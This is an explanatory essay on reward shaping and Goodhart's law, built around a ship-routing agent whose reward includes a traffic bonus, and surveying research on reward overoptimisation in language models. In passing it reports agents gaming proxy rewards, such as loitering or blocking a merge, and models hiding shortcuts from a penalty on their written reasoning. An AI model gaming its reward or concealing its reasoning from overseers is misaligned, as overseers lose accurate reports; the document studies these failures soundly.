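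The general bound can't be made much tighter without knowing more about the task. For example, a patrol vessel that never returns to port might have to choose between two routes. The route in quiet water earns 0.49 of task reward per move, while the route in a busy lane earns no task reward but a bonus of 0.5 per move. The vessel chooses the busy lane and loses 49 points of task reward, 1 point less than the bound.

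Both the bound and the detour ratio assume an agent that optimises perfectly. If the trained agent's combined return falls short of the best by some amount, the possible loss grows by the same amount. Neither the bound nor the ratio covers groundings, which MariNav's task reward leaves out.

### When the task optimum survives

The second line of the proof contains an exact test. The task optimum remains the single best policy if and only if, for every rival policy π,

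J(π\*) − J(π) > B(π) − B(π\*)

A route stays best only if its lead over each rival in task return is larger than the rival's advantage in bonuses. In the example, the direct route leads the lane by 10 points without discounting. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, the lane's bonus total is 15 points higher than the direct route's, so the direct route is no longer best. It remains best with a bonus of 0.139, which gives the lane an advantage of only 4.2 points.

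The test compares differences between routes, so the average size of the bonus is a poor guide to its effect. A large bonus does no harm if the best route earns it too. A very small bonus can change the result when two routes are almost tied, but the agent then loses very little, because its loss can never exceed the extra bonus it gains. A large loss requires a rival route that collects much more bonus than the task optimum, such as a long lane beside a short unused channel.

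A bonus for every move favours longer routes even if all the water is equally busy. Suppose every move on the chart earns 0.5. In a task that never ends, this would favour nothing, because every policy would gain the same total. But a voyage ends, so a longer one collects the bonus more times. Under MariNav's wind penalty, going round a stretch of six windy moves is worth up to five extra moves without the bonus. The bonus halves the net penalty for each extra move, so the ship should accept up to 11.

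The same effect can be much stronger when the reward per move changes sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) examines this effect in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. One common version of this reward is always positive, so it acts as a bonus for staying alive. An agent can then do well in tasks where survival matters, even if the reward captures little of what the expert does. Another version is always negative and encourages the agent to end the episode early. MariNav's bonus is too small to outweigh the penalty for an extra move.

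It therefore matters whether a designer rewards moves through busy water or penalizes moves through quiet water. MariNav could replace its bonus of 0.5 for each busy move with a penalty of 0.5 for each quiet one. The gap between them would be the same, but a busy move would lose 1 point and a quiet one 1.5, so the detour ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. In the example, the direct route and the lane would then tie, each losing 10 points. A penalty also fits the safety argument better, because it applies to each move the ship makes in doubtful water, while a bonus rewards the ship for time spent elsewhere.

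The test also helps explain an experimental result about misplaced rewards. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied game-playing agents that receive extra reward when a vision-language model, which compares images or video with text, judges that they have followed an instruction. The model can reward behaviour that didn't follow the instruction, or fail to reward behaviour that did. They compared artificial reward models that made one error or the other, and the agents' final scores fell further when the model rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents tended to repeat whatever easy action triggered the reward, such as moving in a particular direction.

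They also prove that giving rewards wrongly raises an upper bound on how far an agent may fall short of the best policy, while missing rewards leave the bound unchanged. A higher upper bound doesn't have to mean a worse agent, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Still, the result agrees with the test when no rival earns a bonus, since the best route then stays best without one. If a rival does earn a bonus, a missing bonus matters as much as a wrong one, because bonuses affect the ranking only through the difference between routes. When the best route is little used, a frequency term tends to make both errors together, giving the bonus to the lane and not to the channel.

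### Why rescaling the whole reward changes nothing

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the result of the test, because both sides of the inequality scale equally. If all of MariNav's terms were ten times smaller, the direct route's lead would shrink from 10 points to 1 and the lane's extra bonuses from 15 to 1.5, so the ship would still take the lane. MariNav's adjustment for the length of the task is a rescaling of this kind, so it doesn't weaken the preference for busy water.

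Vaidheeswaran and colleagues write that they also standardised the rewards during training, for which they used Stable-Baselines3, a software library of reinforcement learning algorithms. In statistics, standardising usually means subtracting the average and then dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting an average would have changed the detour ratio, because it shifts the reward for every move by the same amount. For example, taking another 1 point off each move would reduce the ratio at the cap from 2.0 to 1.33.

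Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* shows that the library's tool for scaling rewards divides each reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted return and subtracts nothing. By default it also limits the result to between -10 and 10, but ordinary moves are unlikely to reach those limits. The divisor changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for the bonus and the penalties, so a designer who wants a weaker bonus has to change its size relative to the other terms.

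## Why heavy traffic is an imperfect sign of a good route

The value of a detour to stay in busy water depends on how closely traffic reflects route quality. A transition in the AIS data doesn't include the captain's reason for taking it or the outcome of the voyage. A ship that runs aground still adds to the count for every edge it used, including the one where it grounded.

Some route planners define the best route as the most probable one given data such as traffic flows. *A Survey of Route Recommendations* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and describes it as widely used but not the only one. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Suppose 90% of traffic makes each move on a 30-move route, while only half makes each move on a 10-move route. The long route has a probability of about 4% and the short one about 0.1%, so the planner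 recommends a route three times as long. This may be a correct prediction of what the next driver will do without being a good recommendation.

### Other travellers' reasons

Road trips are good evidence of how often people take the best route, because researchers can compare each trip with the alternatives. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked cars around Minneapolis and St. Paul by GPS and used the cars' speeds to work out the fastest route for each trip. Drivers followed that route exactly on about 34% of all trips, but on only 13.5% of commutes, which are usually longer and have more possible routes. Including routes that differ from the fastest by no more than 10% raises the figures to about 40% and 21.7%.

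Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, put the usual share at 40% to 60%, citing Zhu and Levinson among others. That range fits the looser standard for all trips but is far too high for the commutes.

Repeating a trip doesn't seem to correct this. Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars for up to 18 months and compared each driver's favourite route for a regular trip with the suggestions of an online routing service. In about 53% of cases the favourite was not the service's first choice, and in about 34% none of the driver's routes matched any of its suggestions. Drivers who had made a trip more than 20 times tended to have one dominant route. Lima and colleagues point out that the service could also be wrong, so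 some of these drivers may have known a better route.

Zhu and Levinson found that about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer, so popular routes are rarely terrible. Drivers may also have had good reasons for the extra minutes, such as dropping off a child or stopping for coffee, but an agent that copies the route takes the detour without having those reasons.

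Ships also differ in capability, cargo, schedule pressure and tolerance for risk, as Vaidheeswaran and colleagues note in their Arctic study. Despite these differences, the ships mostly followed similar paths, though at different speeds. Among 123 cargo ships and tankers with at least five voyages each, speed varied much more between vessels than between voyages of the same vessel, but the shape of the route did not. A fleet in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, where MariNav operates, showed no marked differences between vessels either.

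This weakens the objection that past ships had different goals, at least for an agent steering an ordinary cargo ship or tanker. But it doesn't help when all the past ships shared a reason for their route that doesn't apply to the agent's ship. If every ship in the data detours to collect a pilot, the vessels will look alike, and an agent steering a ship that needs no pilot will still learn the detour.

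### A lane that emptied and began to refill

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, announced that they would target Israeli ships in the Red Sea, and they later widened the attacks to other ships. In December, container lines began sending vessels around the Cape of Good Hope instead of through the Suez Canal. Before the attacks, the canal carried 80% of the container capacity on the two routes, according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO in MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026). From 2024 to mid-2026 its share averaged 8%.

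The Suez Canal was the same length and depth in 2024 as in 2023, but ships using the route were being attacked. A planner that favoured the busy lanes of 2023 would have sent ships towards those attacks. If it favoured the busy lanes of 2024 instead, it would now send them around Africa, which takes about two weeks longer.

A bonus built like MariNav's might not have reflected the change at all. Capacity through the canal fell to an average of 141,000 TEU a week (one TEU is the space for a standard 20-foot container). The largest ships carry about 24,000 TEU, so at least about six ships a week must have passed. If the edge weight is a count, twelve crossings earn the full bonus, and the lane would have reached the cap within about two weeks. If the weight is a probability, it would have fallen only where ships bound for the Cape turned away from the others.

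Traffic is now returning to the Suez Canal, whose share reached 36% in the first two weeks of October 2026. By mid-October, 63% of capacity on services between the Far East and Europe was using the Red Sea, according to Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd are moving three more joint services back between December 2026 and January 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*), but any further changes depend on continued stability in the Red Sea.

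Suez traffic rose partly because ships were avoiding trouble elsewhere, so the increase doesn't prove that the route had become safe. gCaptain's *Suez Canal Revival Gathers Pace as Hormuz Crisis Reroutes Ships* (2026) attributes a 42% year-on-year rise in canal revenue in July partly to the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war. gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) reports that container lines sped up their return in September even as the Houthis advanced around Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. During one transit, a frigate shot down a drone that threatened a large container ship.

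The risk also depends on whose ship it is. The Israeli carrier ZIM had still not returned by late October, amid Houthi threats against ships linked to Israel. Ships with Chinese owners have a special status, and Beijing has a channel to the Houthis to arrange safe passage for Chinese tankers, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr's *Σουέζ* (2026). A hundred safe passages by Chinese tankers would therefore be poor evidence that a ZIM ship would be safe. The Arctic finding that vessels behave alike can't extend to routes where attackers choose which ships to target.

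### Empty water and crowded water

A cell with no traffic may be dangerous, or it may be part of a good route that nobody has tried. A preference for well-travelled water would have been right in August 2018, when the passenger ship *Akademik Ioffe* ran aground on an uncharted shoal in the Canadian Arctic. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that none of the crew had previously been through the narrows where it grounded, and that nobody had surveyed them to modern standards.

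Vaidheeswaran and colleagues note that some Arctic corridors that were impassable a decade ago now carry commercial traffic, so a count from ten years ago would be zero for them. Traffic counts also do not distinguish channels that captains rejected from channels they never considered. Even a high count does not show that a route is still safe, because ice conditions can change from one season to the next.

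Heavy traffic adds the danger of colliding with other ships. Ten ships in the same stretch of water make 45 pairs that could collide, and twenty make 190. Doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible collisions and doubles the number of vessels each ship has to avoid. Separate lanes and traffic control can offset much of this, so the risk need not rise as fast.

A busy route can still be dangerous. In January 1971 the freighter *Paracas* and the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* collided in the Dover Strait, one of the world's busiest. Within seven weeks two more ships, the *Brandenburg* and the *Niki*, had struck the wreckage and sunk. Before the first collision, someone counting crossings would have found plenty of evidence that the strait was safe.

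More traffic is thus evidence of a lower risk of grounding and a higher risk of collision. A sensible bonus might rise with the first passages and then fall as the lane gets crowded. MariNav's bonus can stop rising at the cap, but it never falls, and it is no smaller for a ship sailing against the main flow.

### When the agent's own trips enter the record

MariNav's traffic graph is fixed, so the agent can't influence it. That would change if ships began to follow the agent's advice and its designers rebuilt the graph from new AIS data each year. Every voyage would then raise the bonus for taking the same route again, whether or not the route was good.

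Ants can also keep following a busy route when a shorter one is available. In *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant*, Goss, Aron and colleagues (1989) connected a nest to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. Ants lay a chemical trail of pheromone as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on the short branch got back sooner, so its trail built up faster, and colonies usually settled on it. When the researchers added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, colonies generally stayed on the long branch because its trail evaporated too slowly for the ants to abandon it.

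A formula fitted to the behaviour of the same species shows how strong this effect is. In *The Self-Organizing Exploratory Pattern of the Argentine Ant* (1990), Deneubourg and colleagues modelled an ant's choice between two branches as

chance of taking the short branch = (20 + S)² / [(20 + S)² + (20 + L)²]

where S and L are the numbers of ants that have already used the short and long branches. With no earlier ants the chance is 50%. After 100 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, it is 2.7%, and after 500 it is about 0.15%. The length of the branch does not appear in the formula. It matters only through how quickly ants complete the trip and reinforce the trail, and the colony loses that advantage if one branch has a head start.

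The same thing could happen to a ship-routing agent whose bonus depends on a count. Suppose a port is 20 moves away by one route and 22 by another, and ships have crossed every edge on both routes five times. Each move then earns a bonus of 0.358. With only MariNav's progress, base and frequency terms, and no discounting, the shorter route scores 27.2 and the longer one 25.9. Ice then closes the shorter route for a season, and seven ships follow the agent's advice and take the longer one. Each edge on the longer route now has twelve crossings, enough for the full bonus of 0.5, and the route's score rises to 29. When the ice melts and the designers retrain the agent on the new counts, the longer route earns the higher reward.

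The detour ratio between these two routes is now 1.28, so the agent would stay with the detour even if it were 25% longer. The cap limits this bias, because if the shorter route also reached twelve crossings, both would earn 0.5 per move and the agent would prefer the shorter one again. But an agent that follows its reward has no reason to make those crossings, so other ships would have to make them.

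The same problem arises in ant colony optimisation, a method computer scientists based on the ants' behaviour. Simulated ants build many candidate solutions, such as tours through a set of cities, and strengthen the trail on the links they used. If the trail on one set of links becomes too strong relative to the others, all the ants build the same tour and the search stalls. *MAX–MIN Ant System* (Stützle and Hoos, 2000) guards against this by keeping every trail between a minimum and a maximum strength. All trails start at the maximum, which reduces the effect of early luck, and the program can reset them if the search still stalls. Only the best ant of a round, or the best so far, adds to the trail, and it adds more for a shorter tour.

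The upper limit is the strength a trail would approach if the best possible tour reinforced it in every round and a fixed share evaporated each time. The designer sets the lower limit by choosing how likely an ant should be to reproduce the whole best solution after the search has settled. Suppose a voyage has 20 moves with five possible exits at each, and the designer chooses 5%. The ant must then take the favoured exit with a probability of 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, at each move. The other four exits split the remaining 14%, or about 3.5% each. If trail strength alone determines the choice, the minimum must be about 4% of the maximum.

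MariNav's frequency term has an upper limit but nothing that keeps unused routes under consideration. If the action mask removes edges without past traffic, the agent can never choose them. The larger difference is that Stützle and Hoos reinforce good tours, while a traffic count rises with every voyage. AIS reports identify each vessel, so designers could exclude ships that followed the agent's advice from the count, but they would probably miss captains who copied those ships.

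### Where traffic carries real information

Traffic is still useful evidence. Charts can be out of date, and MariNav has no depth data. Much of the relevant knowledge isn't in any database. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues observe that a small number of ice navigators hold the expertise needed for Arctic routes, and that nobody has recorded it in a form that others can easily reuse. The navigators' tracks are one of the few records of it. Tracks can also reflect a captain's decision to follow a local rule or keep well clear of a shoal, which helps an agent that knows about neither.

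How much a safe passage proves depends on the danger. Suppose each passage carries the same independent risk. If n ships have passed safely, we can rule out with 95% confidence any risk above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Twelve safe passages, enough for the full bonus if the weight is a count, rule out only risks above 22%. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. So for dangers that vary from voyage to voyage, such as storms or attacks, MariNav's cap is much too low to separate safe water from dangerous water.

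Rocks are different because they don't move. If twelve ships have followed exactly the same track, a thirteenth with no greater draught will almost certainly clear the bottom too, provided the water level is no lower. Even one track is good evidence of sufficient depth. But MariNav's grid loses some of this detail because its cells are about 6.5 km across, so the thirteenth ship can follow the same sequence of cells and still pass several kilometres from the others.

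### Learning more from past routes than a count

One alternative is to compare whole routes. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, a 2025 conference paper, trained an agent to plan deliveries by vehicles with limited capacity. Its reward is

−(1 − β) × distance − β × arc difference

where the arc difference is the number of legs in the new route that are missing from a past route, averaged over the past routes. The designer sets β between 0, which considers only distance, and 1, which considers only similarity. This is a penalty for leaving familiar legs, so the agent can't gain by adding more of them, as it can with a bonus per move.

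During training, the agent compares pairs of its own routes and learns to make the one with the higher reward more likely. With β at 0, an average of 31.3% of the legs in its routes did not appear in the past routes. This fell to 22.9% at a β of 0.9 and 12.5% at 1. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 had a larger effect than raising it from 0 to 0.9, probably because distances and numbers of legs are in different units, so a β of 0.9 doesn't mean that similarity counts for 90% of the decision.

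Pan and colleagues generated the past routes in this experiment instead of collecting them from real drivers. They multiplied the distances between stops by random factors from 0.8 to 1.2, found a good route for the altered distances, and then varied that route at random. The agent learned to reproduce these invented preferences, but the only benefit of following them was that its routes resembled the past ones. They also don't report how much longer the routes became as β rose.

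Kim and colleagues go further and estimate the penalty that each driver seems to attach to each stretch of road, depending on the trip and the traffic. They choose the penalties so that the route with the lowest total penalty matches the one the driver took. This can account for a driver who avoids motorways in the rain, which a traffic count can't. But the method assumes that drivers always take the route that seems best to them, so it treats wrong turns as preferences.

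The Arctic study applies a similar idea to ships, with rewards based on 20 features. The routes favoured by a reward that depends on ice can change when the ice moves, unlike those favoured by a traffic count. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tried both a weighted sum, on which a new agent learned to loiter, and a more flexible neural network. The network gave the actual moves of unfamiliar ships about 30% more probability than the weighted sum did. Adding a separate hidden profile for each vessel made the predictions worse.

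Better predictions of the next move did not produce better voyages. Complete routes generated from the network's reward were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. A new agent trained on the same reward reached its destination on 59% of voyages, compared with about 9% for random moves. The best version reached 81%. It separated the reward for being in a place from a shaping term that helps only with learning, and the new agent received only the reward for being in a place.

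Even this reward does not include water depth among its 20 features, although the traffic count is most useful for showing where the water is deep enough. The model can therefore learn about shoals only indirectly, from the positions that ships avoided.

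## What happens when a proxy is optimised too hard

Training raises an agent's score by any means that works, including exploiting errors in the proxy, but those errors don't always do serious damage. For example, the port is 20 moves away by a direct route and 30 by a busy lane. At a bonus of 0.5 the lane scores higher, and longer training only makes the agent more certain to choose it. Each voyage is then ten moves longer than necessary, but no worse than that, because the agent has no better way to raise its score. This is called *bounded bias*. The policy that scores best is no longer the best one for the task, but the size of the bonus limits the loss.

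In a *collapse*, further optimisation keeps raising the proxy while the true objective keeps falling, in some cases to its lowest possible value.

The ship avoids a collapse because its score includes the task reward. Losing a point of task return lowers the score by a point, so the agent accepts that loss only if it gains at least a point of bonus. The loss bound holds for the same reason. This protection fails if the bonus has no limit, if the score omits something that matters, or if the agent reaches situations where traffic and safety are no longer correlated.

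### From a small bias to a collapse

If the edge weight is a count, removing the cap on MariNav's frequency term could make circling in a busy lane score higher than sailing straight to port. The detour ratio, 1/(1 − f), grows without limit as the bonus f approaches 1, and an uncapped bonus passes 1 at 148 crossings. In a lane with 5,000 crossings, the bonus would be about 1.7. With only the progress, base and frequency terms, and no discounting, a ship there would gain 0.7 from every extra move. It would score 54 if it sailed straight to port in 20 moves, but 110 if it circled in the lane and arrived on its hundredth move, the last that MariNav allows. With the cap at 0.5, every extra move loses at least half a point, so circling always lowers the score.

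A cap doesn't help when the score leaves something out. Suppose cutting a corner near a shoal takes three moves instead of four but adds a 1% risk of grounding, and a grounding is as bad as 10,000 extra moves. The shortcut saves one move but adds expected damage equivalent to 100 moves. An agent with no frequency term takes it, and would do so even at a 50% risk, because groundings don't affect its score. A bonus of 0.5 per move on the longer, busier route would keep the ship there, since that route would lose 2 points in total and the shortcut would lose 3. A bonus that biases the agent on one voyage can therefore prevent a much larger loss on another.

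Traffic, like many other records of human choices, also doesn't separate means from ends. Captains enter a channel because of where it leads, so a bonus for entering it rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go in an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. When it leaves, it moves to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step, and then to a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

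Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to +1 because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays on the stepping stone forever scores 1 per step, while one that keeps repeating the cycle scores about 0.21. Under the true reward, staying there loses 1 point per step, the worst average any policy can achieve.

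The new reward is only a twentieth of the goal's, but the agent can collect it on every step, whereas it can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps. Here, staying becomes the better choice once the stepping stone's reward passes about 0.2. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others lead towards high rewards, have little reward themselves, and are easy to revisit. A port and the busy water outside it fit this description well. MariNav's agent would have the same reason to loiter there if its bonus outweighed the penalty for a move. The Arctic agent of Vaidheeswaran and colleagues did loiter, and its learned reward didn't guarantee that loitering would be unprofitable.

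Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error. If people compare single moves and judge each by where it leads, the method learns how promising a state is and treats that as the state's reward. But their theorems about collapse cover only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a general result to later work.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure, applied to traffic

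*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The four kinds often occur together, and the frequency term fits some of them much better than others.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected size of the effect. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

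variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, a route whose traffic score is 2 units above average is expected to be only 1 unit above average in quality. Busier routes are still better on average, since this kind of noise alone cannot make quality fall as the score rises. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, questions whether this effect belongs under Goodhart's law.

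*Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to counter, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But discounting every route's score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. The discount can change which route is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others, such as a count of five crossings compared with one of 5,000. The assumption that errors are independent also fits traffic data poorly. If every ship detours to collect a pilot, every track contains the same error, and more data won't average it out.

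*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values far outside the range in which anyone observed it working. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond it. The concept fits MariNav poorly on single edges, because a capped bonus gives the agent no reason to seek out extreme counts. It fits whole routes better. The ships in the traffic record were travelling to destinations, so an agent that joins busy edges into a circle makes a voyage unlike those that made the edges busy. Each edge may be safe, but the edges' popularity is not evidence that the circle is a good route.

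Manheim and Garrabrant include changes of regime here, such as instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. The Red Sea attacks, which made a previously safe lane dangerous, left the proxy out of date, which is a different problem from over-optimisation. The attacks didn't begin because someone pushed traffic to an extreme, and they would have made a count from 2023 misleading even for an agent that barely optimised it.

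*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in a windy area that they alter the wind. For ships, deep water can cause both heavy traffic and safe passages, but sending more ships through a channel doesn't make it deeper. MariNav could fail this way only if its designers rebuilt the graph from voyages that followed the agent's advice, as in the earlier example where seven ships avoiding ice gave a longer route the higher score.

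In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. The usual example, which may be untrue, is that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A port that wanted more business could similarly broadcast false AIS positions to make its channel look busy. MariNav's published design includes no specific defence against this.

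Manheim and Garrabrant write the cobra case as the sum of an agent's original goal and the regulator's metric, which has the same form as a task reward plus a shaping term. A ship circling for bonuses fits that formula, but comparing it to a cobra breeder is strained, because the breeders had interests before anyone offered a reward, while the ship's agent has only the reward its designers wrote. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and the ship illustrates the problem, since its circling could count as extremal or adversarial.

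### What happened when researchers optimised harder

In a traffic simulation from 2022, better optimisers produce a worse result. A learned policy controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learn to merge, but larger ones learn to hold the car on the on-ramp, because merging would slow down the many cars already on the motorway.

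In a hypothetical example, if 19 cars travel at 100 km/h while one waits to merge, the average speed of all 20 is 95 km/h. If the waiting car merges and everyone slows to 90 km/h, the average drops to 90. Holding the car back therefore gives a higher average speed, even though that car never finishes its journey. The average hides the waiting car, just as the total score in MariNav hides a grounding.

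The same research varied the size of the network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so good results from a weak agent did not guarantee good results from a stronger one. For example, a ship-routing agent that has never circled for bonuses may not have discovered that it can.

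Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, from improvement to decline, in language models. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to check every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score showed whether the answers were improving by the standard the researchers had chosen.

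They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. If d is the square root of that divergence, the large model's score followed

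best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first part of each formula describes the early gains and the second the growing harm. Under the best-of-n formula, the gains disappear entirely at twice the distance where the score peaks. With reinforcement learning this happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a curve drawn through existing data.

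Larger reward models and more training data reduced the harm, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise can't explain a falling score. As an example of extremal Goodhart, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were usually better may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps.

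A larger language model didn't over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one, which seems to conflict with the on-ramp result from the motorway simulation, where a larger network could find a strategy that smaller ones missed. But only two sizes of language model were compared, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both could write reasonable answers from the start. Size may matter mainly when it lets a model find a new exploit.

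The fitted formula also predicts that regularly retraining the reward model on fresh judgements would reduce the harm, if the constants stay the same each time. Rebuilding a traffic graph each year would help similarly only if the new tracks came from captains choosing their own routes.

In the more recent *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

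The flat true reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, understates the damage from optimisation. On 320 test questions, the original model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model gave a usable answer to only about one question in nine. It was right only 7.2% of the time, but it was also wrong only 3.7% of the time, so its average reward fell only to 0.035.

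The likely cause was response length. The model could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and was instructed to put its answer last. As its responses grew longer, they reached the limit before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but a test with a higher limit would settle this. They trained one model once, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

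The caps on the proxy in this experiment didn't prevent the collapse. The reward for length stopped rising at about 308 words, but the model couldn't fit that many into its 256 tokens, so that cap never took effect. A tighter cap would still have left correctness out of the score. MariNav's cap works because the same score also penalises every move. Without a task reward to counterbalance it, even a capped proxy can completely determine what an agent learns to do.

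A penalty can fail in a similar way. When developers penalise a model for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty if it stops mentioning them, even if it takes just as many.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

Suppose the quality of possible routes follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is accurate except for one route in a thousand, where a data fault adds 20 points. A planner that picks the best-scoring of 100 random routes will usually encounter no faulty ones, and the route it picks has an average quality of about 2.3. If it searches 1,000 routes, it will probably find at least one faulty route and choose it. The average quality drops to about 1.4, even though the planner has more routes to choose from and the faulty routes are, on average, no worse than the others.

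El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general version of this result, in which the effect of over-optimising depends on the tail of the error, meaning how likely very large gaps between proxy and goal are. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the proxy becomes useless, from a *strong* one, where it becomes harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) combines this with later work that adds a *benign* case, where optimisation remains useful because very good outcomes are more common than very large errors. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the case changes from benign to weak to strong. In the worst strong cases, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

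These proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue more broadly that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have so many aspects that a proxy can miss. They also point out that nobody can measure the tail of an error without knowing the true goal, so nobody can tell beforehand at what point optimisation will turn harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

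MariNav's frequency term is a much easier case. With the cap, it can distort the score by at most 0.5 per move on a voyage of limited length, so its effect on task return has no heavy tail. The cost of a grounding is heavy-tailed because groundings are rare and can be enormously expensive. This is dangerous if high-scoring routes are also risky, as when the quickest way to port passes over a shoal. An agent that searches more thoroughly will find more of those routes.

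### What the theory assumes about the agent

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) credits Skalse and colleagues (2022) with formally defining reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers the expected true reward. One might therefore call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy could raise it while lowering the true reward. A proxy can fail this strict test without causing much harm.

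With almost any proxy, a higher proxy return can come with a lower true return. Both returns are weighted sums of how often the agent makes each move, which is called the occupancy measure. Starting from a policy that sometimes tries every move, the agent can make some moves slightly more often and others slightly less. Some such adjustment will raise the proxy return and lower the true return, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

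Even MariNav's smaller bonus of 0.139 fails this test, because it makes a busy route of 22 moves score higher than an empty one of 20. A bonus that is hackable in this sense can cause some loss, but the test doesn't show how large the loss is or whether training will lead to it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the far stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Such an agent achieves little and does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm.

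Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain to avoid this. It rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows how its environment works and finds the policy with exactly the highest expected proxy reward, and that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and never corrects it. It also assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about.

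The required amount of information can be modest. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent can bring about any given outcome in only one environment in a million, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The number becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that describing one outcome for an AI system that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

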